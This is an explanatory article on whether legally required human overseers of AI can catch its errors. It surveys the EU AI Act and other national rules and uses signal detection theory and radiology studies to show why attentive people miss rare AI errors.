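# Human overseers required by law: can they be made competent to catch AI failures?

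## What a designated overseer does and how catching errors is counted

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) watch a system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require such oversight for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis, and oblige organisations to assign it to people with suitable training and authority. A competent overseer is expected to stop the errors that engineers could not remove. People doubted this before the laws existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

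*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight that came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately assigns oversight to particular people and trains them for it. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding because the person must recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person rejects bad outputs and accepts good ones so reliably that person and system together do better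 than either would alone.

### A scan to sign

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall. An AI tool searches the head CT scan for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist reads the images and signs the report. If the tool misses a thin layer of blood along the inside of the skull and marks nothing, the radiologist has to notice the blood without a mark to guide her. She has to know that it is blood and that the tool is therefore wrong. She also needs the power to sign a report that contradicts the tool, and she has to sign it before the patient goes home.

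According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an effective overseer has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and wants to do the job properly. Real arrangements often lack one of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Doctors who received treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology often lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge them.

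*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) reports that the tool missed 11 bleeds, ten of them low-grade, and raised 46 false alarms, about a third of them over harmless calcium deposits. The final radiology reports differed from the experts' verdict in three cases, and the tool had been right in all three. The radiologists and the tool therefore failed on different scans, which is the main reason to hope that one can correct the other.

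An AI tool's false alarm is easier to notice than a missed bleed, because a false alarm directs the reader to a spot on the image and a missed bleed gives no such cue. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), which covered 3,902 emergency head scans, shows examples of false alarms that readers could often dismiss at a glance. People miss bleeds too. In that study, the tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had overlooked, and a second radiologist found only 16 of those.

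### Overseer, user and auditor

The radiologist in the example both uses the tool and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues also say that one person can hold both roles. In their own head CT example, radiologists and emergency doctors who consult the tool's marks and decide on treatment are users. A senior radiologist who checks diagnoses, or a clinical safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's accuracy, is an overseer. But a front-line radiologist who spots a wrong output and overrides it is also overseeing the tool, in real time.

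A designated overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system's output and step in when it fails. A user who happens to catch a mistake has not been assigned this job. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) distinguishes the two by their authority. One part applies to everybody who works with a system's decisions or recommendations. Another applies only where operators supervise the system and may suspend it or disregard its decisions. This part covers, among other things, whether they can halt the whole system without reprisal and whether they have a maximum workload per shift.

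An auditor samples past decisions, perhaps a tenth of the log in the checklist's example, and looks for errors that everyone missed. This can lead to a repair of the system or a change in procedure, which may prevent many later failures, but it comes too late for a patient who has already gone home with a bleed. The EDPS calls real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because the person can still act before the output takes effect.

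### How a watching person fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term both to overlooking problems that a system has not flagged and to acting on its bad advice. For example, a radiologist might see blood on a scan but decide that she must be mistaken because the AI tool found nothing wrong.

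It is hard to measure how often an AI system misleads the people using it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports a 2012 proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. That requires a record of the person's judgement before they see the AI's output. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the tool misled a radiologist who missed a bleed or whether the radiologist would have missed it anyway.

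Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. The person may never see evidence that the system is wrong, because she has stopped looking. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do in an emergency department. Deskilling, which takes longer, is the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automation, so that a radiologist who once would have seen the thin layer of blood no longer does.

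### Counting catches

Three rates describe how an overseer handles an AI's outputs. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that she corrects or stops. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she rejects. The override rate is the share of all outputs that she rejects, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Overseer A corrects 30 of the 50 and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 correct ones. Overseer B corrects 48 and wrongly rejects 20. Assume also that every override turns a wrong output into a right one or a right output into a wrong one. This holds when only two answers are possible, such as bleed or no bleed. With more possible answers, a person can reject one wrong answer and put another in its place. Under the assumption,

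errors that remain = AI errors − errors corrected + correct outputs rejected.

Overseer A leaves 50 − 30 + 38 = 58 errors, more than the AI made by itself. Overseer B leaves 50 − 48 + 20 = 22. Yet both overrode 68 outputs, an override rate of 6.8%.

An overseer reduces the number of errors only if her catch rate, divided by her wrongful override rate, exceeds the ratio of correct to wrong outputs. In the example that ratio is 950 to 50, or 19. Overseer A scores 15 and Overseer B about 46, so only B reduces errors. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the threshold rises to 99, and an overseer who catches every error but also rejects 1% of correct outputs barely reduces the number of errors.

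Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result. If the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, and the final decision always follows the two when they agree, then the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrongful ones. They tested this on seven sets of clinical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The pair did better than either alone in three sets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and wrongful overrides outnumbered correct ones.

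The table compares two of these cases with the invented overseers. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI with a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. The rates are calculated from the published counts.

| | AI outputs | AI errors | Errors corrected (catch rate) | Correct outputs rejected (wrongful override rate) | Override rate | Errors that remain |
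|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 1,000 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 38 (4.0%) | 6.8% | 58 |
| Overseer B | 1,000 | 50 | 48 (96%) | 20 (2.1%) | 6.8% | 22 |
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 306 | 203 (66%) | 249 (20%) | 29% | 352 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 10,580 | 2,865 | 1,199 (42%) | 424 (5.5%) | 15% | 2,090 |

The radiologists caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. Their accuracy was 76% alone and 77% with the AI, lower than the 80% the AI scored by itself. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The knee counts fit that explanation poorly, because the radiologists' main problem was deferring too little. They gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong AI answer 21 times, but kept a wrong first judgement against a correct AI answer 238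 times.

These counts treat all errors as equally serious, which a hospital would not do. If the 30 errors that Overseer A corrects are missed bleeds and the 38 she introduces are false alarms, she may well be worth having. She does more good than harm if a corrected error matters more than 38/30, or about 1.3, times as much as an introduced one.

Organisations like the override rate because they can calculate it from a log without knowing whether any output was right. For the other two rates, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong by convening experts, following up patients or planting known errors in the work. Even careful studies do this incompletely. In the comparison of three commercial tools, experts reviewed only the 385 scans that at least one of two radiologists and three algorithms did not call negative, so the study did not count any bleed that all five missed.

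Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against reading the override rate by itself. A rate near zero may come from overseers approving outputs without checking them, but it may also come from an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room for disagreement. A high rate may reflect weariness with constant alerts rather than vigilance. The EDPS checklist sensibly lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as separate indicators.

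### Compared with what

Whether a person and an AI do better together depends on what a study compares them with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better on its own. The results varied widely between experiments, and neither average predicts the result in a given clinic or office.

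An employer can decide whether to give staff an AI tool by comparing people who use it with people working alone. That comparison is a poor measure of oversight, since most of the gain may come from the AI. Comparing people who use the AI with the AI alone is closer to measuring oversight, because it shows whether the person adds anything. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) made this comparison for brain bleeds. The most sensitive of its three AI services also raised the most false alarms, so the work left for a checker depends on which product the hospital buys.

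Neither comparison isolates the effect of appointing or training an overseer. A radiologist signs the scan report with or without a law, so any errors she catches show the value of a second look by a radiologist. The legal duty adds a formal assignment, some training and a guarantee of authority. Measuring what these contribute requires comparing people who check the same AI on the same cases with the same time, and who differ only in whether they were named as overseer or only in whether they were trained. If a study changes both at once, its results won't show which one mattered.

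Sánchez gives an example of how easily a study can miss this. Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had all had 20 hours of training in AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive language-model advice that was either sound or contained serious errors in three of six cases. Those who received the bad advice reasoned less accurately, despite their training. Because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether, or how much, the training helped.

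Much of the evidence on overseers comes from studies that did not make this comparison, and each kind can support only some conclusions. Theory and laboratory work help explain why rare errors are hard to see. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong, so they can compute both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, but they often make the AI fail far more often than a deployed system would. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Records from hospitals, public agencies and content moderation cover real work with real consequences but often contain little beyond overrides. Studies of skill loss mostly compare the same people or units before and after automation is introduced, when other things may also have changed. Accident inquiries and court records reconstruct a single failure in detail but leave out the days when the overseer caught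 the error. Surveys and interviews are the best source on whether overseers have the time, knowledge and backing to intervene, but a weak source on how many errors they miss, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

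## What laws require: literacy, training and authority

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for oversight between two organisations. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. For the head CT tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. Both have to enable the radiologist who reads the scans to catch the tool's mistakes, but she has no duties of her own under the Act.

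Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. Article 14 governs how providers design the system, and Article 26(2) governs how deployers choose overseers. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale.

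### What the provider must make possible

As the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page shows, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

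- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

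The provider must supply a system and information that make these things possible, but it does not have to show that any overseer has done them. The item on automation bias is the hardest to verify. A software company can put a warning in the manual or on the screen, but it cannot know whether a radiologist still has it in mind during a night shift. The item also requires only awareness, and someone who knows all about automation bias can still give way to it.

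The list also fits some failures better than others. A stop button helps when a system has visibly gone wrong. When a CT tool that normally misses one bleed in ten misses another, it is performing as its makers expect, so the radiologist has no anomaly to detect. She has to interpret that output correctly and disregard it.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person tends to follow the first, the figure moves back towards 20%, so it is important that they verify the match separately. Requiring two confirmations also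 means that more true matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair will reject almost 10%.

The two-person rule has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. It does not apply to them if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

### What the deployer must arrange

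The AI Act's central requirement is that deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page. The Act doesn't specify how much training is necessary or how a hospital should establish competence. It doesn't mention time either, although a radiologist with 90 seconds per scan could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support. Under Article 26(3), deployers can decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

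Article 26 also supports the overseer by requiring the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record the final decision as well as the AI's output, an inspector could calculate how often the overseer overrode the AI, but not what share of its errors the overseer caught.

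Some deployers must also put their oversight plans in writing. Article 27 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, and the deployer normally reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator can therefore learn who is supposed to oversee the system, but the deployer does not have to submit evidence that the oversight works.

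Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A bank that does this with a high-risk credit model must meet the design duties of Article 14 as well as choose competent overseers.

Neither article defines "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) states that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias or whether they understand a system's limits well enough. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

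### The softening of the literacy duty

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures to "support the development of" literacy. Organisations must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

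In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed going further, by dropping the organisations' duty and having the Commission and the member states promote literacy instead. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, supported the change. The consumer organisation BEUC objected, as did the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which wanted providers and deployers to keep ensuring a sufficient level of literacy. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS argued that any new duty on governments should complement rather than replace the duty on the organisations that build and use AI (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Parliament's committees proposed that organisations support the improvement of literacy, and the final text is close to that.

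In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council gave two reasons for the softer duty: a strict obligation would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and it would burden smaller firms in particular. The first reason has some merit, since a shop that uses a chatbot to draft product descriptions does not need the training a hospital needs. On the second, the Commission estimated that its proposal to drop the literacy duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, over half of the €429.5 million it expected from the whole package. But the final law keeps a version of the duty. According to Niestadt, the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Without an estimate of what weaker training would cost, it is hard to judge whether the saving is worthwhile.

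The change is smaller than it looks, because "to their best extent" was never a guarantee. AI Campus, a platform that teaches AI skills, welcomed the result as a pragmatic recalibration in *EU AI Act* (2026). For designated overseers of high-risk systems, Article 26(2) matters more, and the amendment did not change it. The softening has more effect on people who check AI that is not high-risk, because Article 4 is the Act's only general training duty for them. Article 26 does not yet apply, so for now Article 4 is the only such duty for everyone else too.

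### Later dates and older systems

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A company that screens job applicants with AI therefore has until December 2027 to appoint competent overseers, and a hospital with an AI medical device has until August 2028.

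Many systems will stay exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, this rule applies to the type and model, not to each copy. If a company sells the first copy of a CT tool in July 2028, a private hospital could buy the same tool in 2031, and neither the company nor the hospital would owe the duties in Articles 14 and 26, provided the design had stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption's reach depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update AI models often, and if retraining counts, few tools will stay exempt for three years.

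The amendment also removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalents of some of these rules into machinery law by August 2028. These include the design requirements, and so Article 14, but not Article 26. Unless machinery law fills the gap in some other way, a factory will receive an AI safety system that somebody can oversee, but it will not have to appoint a competent person to do so.

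For medical devices and the other products still in that group, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26.

### Which duties carry fines

Article 99 of the Act, given in its amended form on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed provisions. The list includes Article 26 and covers Article 14 indirectly, through Article 16, which obliges providers to meet the design requirements. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, which matters for oversight because public bodies decide on benefits, asylum and policing.

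Article 4 is not on the list, but it can still be enforced because member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, and these can include fines. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to fine breaches of any applicable provision, listed or not, up to the same maximum. But the AI Office mainly supervises AI systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An ordinary hospital or bank that neglects AI literacy can therefore be penalised only under national law.

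### A draft standard and unfinished guidance

Most providers will look to technical standards to see what Article 14 requires in practice. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Europe's standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

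Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems more practical than the Act. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, and on reviewing who is assigned to oversight. It separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. One clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Depending on its final wording, that clause could become the closest thing in EU law to a check on whether overseers resist wrong output.

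The draft will help deployers less. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It includes training material for overseers, but its only heading on reviewer competence is in the part on remote biometric identification. A hospital may not learn from it whether its radiologists are competent to oversee a CT tool. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, offers guidance on human oversight, with a comment period ending on 16 February 2026 (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025).

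People also disagree about how the standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission over the organisations that develop the standards. This matters for oversight because the drafters in effect decide what a provider has to do about automation bias.

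The Commission must also issue guidelines on the design requirements and on Article 26. It planned to issue both sets in 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In May 2026, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described them as a future addition. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

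According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the draft a system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, because their involvement does not change the system's purpose. An employer therefore cannot avoid the Act's high-risk rules by having a manager approve the AI's ranking of job applicants.

### When a human reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human really takes part in the original decision,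 so organisations have a good reason to say that someone checked it.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, even though someone at the bank makes the final choice.

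The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the requirement of real human involvement to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, noting among other things that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

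The ruling shows that a court can examine a claim of human review rather than accept it. It does not show how often Uber's reviewers missed errors, because the court was deciding whether there had been a real review, not how good the review was.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Companies may now make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't list what a reviewer needs, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

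California's privacy regulator is more exact. Its 2025 rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A business that uses the technology in place of human decision-making must give notice, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business falls outside these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

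This is a usable test, and an investigator could check each part by interviewing the reviewer and looking at her work. But it concerns her position and method, so a reviewer who understands the output and examines it carefully passes even if she agrees with every wrong answer.

### Rules for governments and other national laws

US federal rules on overseers' skill are more demanding than Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires competence but no assessment of it. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies must periodically train operators on the specific system and how the agency uses it, and must assess them. The memorandum doesn't specify the form of the assessment. A multiple-choice quiz after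 an online course and a set of cases with known AI errors could both qualify, but only the set of cases would indicate how often operators catch errors. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular use.

Canada has no general AI statute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Federal departments follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whose requirements increase with the decision's impact. At the two highest of its four levels, a person must make the final decision and staff must complete training courses. At the top level, the training recurs and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed it, but completion doesn't prove competence. In Quebec, private businesses that make fully automated decisions about people must let those people present their case to an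 employee who is able to review the decision.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI, or services that use it, to have people manage and supervise it. The Act also imposes duties on risk management, explanation and record-keeping. The statute itself does not specify what training or authority the supervisors need.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has been reconsidering it since. The original text let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore evidence of what they first intended, but not a safe guide to what a Colorado employer must do today. Unlike the AI Act, it placed human review at the appeal stage. A reviewer at that stage sees only contested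 decisions, so cannot catch an error that the person affected never notices.

Most of these rules specify who should do the checking or what that person should be able to do. The EU, for example, requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints. None of the rules requires an organisation to measure how many of the AI's errors its overseers catch. Similar requirements exist in aviation, where pilots must pass recurrent skills checks and airport screeners are tested with images of fictitious weapons. The table compares the rules on AI by what they require for the overseer.

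| Rule | Training | Test of competence | Authority | Time | Proof that errors are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support literacy | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for the two-person check | No | System must allow override and stop | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes, as "necessary" | No, though competence is a condition | Yes | Not named; perhaps part of "support" | No |
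| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | No | No, though competence is a condition | Yes | No | No |
| UK reform of 2025 | No | No | Implied by "meaningful" | No | No |
| California privacy rules | No, but must know how to interpret output | No | Yes | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Periodic and system-specific | Yes, in a form the agency chooses | Human intervention, in general terms | No | No |
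| Canadian federal directive | Courses at the two highest levels | No, only proof of completion at the top level | Human makes final decision at the two highest levels | No | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not specified | No | Human supervision, in general terms | No | No |
| Colorado, text of 2024 | No | No | Human review on appeal | No | No |

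## Why attentive people miss rare AI errors

Overseer A in the earlier example caught 60% of the AI's errors but rejected 4% of its correct outputs, which left more errors than the AI made by itself. She may be poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or she may override too readily. Signal detection theory, developed in the mid-twentieth century for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers detecting an AI's errors.

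### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because a correct output can look odd and a wrong one can look normal. In the simplest version, the suspicion levels for each group form a bell curve, and the two curves have equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which she overrides the output.

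Overseer A's two rates determine her threshold and her sensitivity. She rejects 4% of correct outputs, and 4% of a bell curve lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above its peak. With the peak for correct outputs set at 0, her threshold is therefore 1.75. She catches 60% of wrong outputs, which puts their peak 0.25 above her threshold, at 2.0. Her sensitivity, the distance between the two peaks, is about 2.0. Overseer B, who caught 96% of wrong outputs and rejected 2.1% of correct ones, has a sensitivity of about 3.8.

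The same sum changes the picture of the two medical studies in the earlier table. The radiologists who read knee scans had a much higher catch rate than the endoscopists, yet sensitivity comes out at about 1.3 for the radiologists and 1.4 for the endoscopists. The radiologists were no better at recognising errors. They overrode on weaker evidence. (Pooling many doctors makes these figures rough.)

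Training can change an overseer's sensitivity or her threshold. For example, two courses might each raise Overseer A's catch rate from 60% to 80%. The first only makes her more suspicious, and her wrongful overrides rise from 38 to about 117 per 1,000 outputs. The second teaches her what the AI's errors look like, which raises her sensitivity to 2.6 and leaves her wrongful overrides at 38. The courses would look equally good in a study that reported only the catch rate. Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two groups with identical accuracy may use different thresholds and make different kinds of error.

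Sensitivity also depends on what the overseer can see. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and she interprets them correctly. Training can help her notice and interpret cues, but not if her screen doesn't show them.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An overseer who sees one job applicant at a time may have no evidence that the system ranks women lower than equally qualified men, because that pattern appears only across many applicants.

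### The best threshold when errors are rare

A sensible overseer overrides when the expected harm of accepting an output exceeds the expected harm of rejecting it. Her best threshold depends on her sensitivity, on how common errors are and on what each mistake costs, as the appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Two steps give the answer. First calculate

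β = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrongful override ÷ cost of a missed error).

She should override once her level of suspicion is β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With equal bell curves, that happens at

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

Overseer A has a sensitivity of 2.0. If 5% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 95/5 = 19 and the best threshold is 1 + ln(19)/2.0 = 2.47. That is 0.47 above the peak of the curve for wrong outputs, and 32% of that curve lies above the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for a better AI and for misses that are worse than false alarms.

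| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in wrongful overrides | β | Best threshold | Catch rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Wrongful overrides per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 2.47 | 32% | 16 | 6 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 85% | 42 | 157 |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 1.80 | 58% | 6 | 36 |

A low catch rate can therefore be rational. If Overseer A raised her threshold from 1.75 to 2.47, she would catch 16 errors instead of 30, but her total of missed errors and wrongful overrides would fall from 58 to about 40. Her present threshold is right only if a missed error is about four times as harmful as a wrongful override, which is easily true of a missed brain bleed. A hospital that wants a high catch rate should say how many false alarms it will accept, because with 1% of outputs wrong and misses 20 times as harmful, even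 the best threshold brings six wrongful overrides for every error caught.

Errors become harder to catch as AI improves. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the overseer's optimal catch rate drops from 32% to 10% when the share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 1%, even though she is as able and attentive as before. In practice, she may also become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model and reaches a compatible result, that a general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

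Greater sensitivity helps a lot. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as wrongly overriding a correct output, an overseer with a sensitivity of 3 should catch 49% of errors, compared with 10% for one with a sensitivity of 2. The more sensitive overseer would wrongly override only about one in 1,000 outputs.

These figures assume an overseer who knows the error rate and the costs. Few real overseers know either, and organisations rarely tell them.

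### People who search for rare things

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the theory predicts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues later traced it mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target, with sensitivity largely unchanged. People also gave up searching sooner, a separate problem from weighing the evidence strictly, because someone who stops looking never collects the evidence.

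Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) objected, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key. Their volunteers got into the habit of pressing "no", and the effect largely disappeared once they could correct a response. This habit explains less of what happens in a clinic. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. In a test set where half the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12%.

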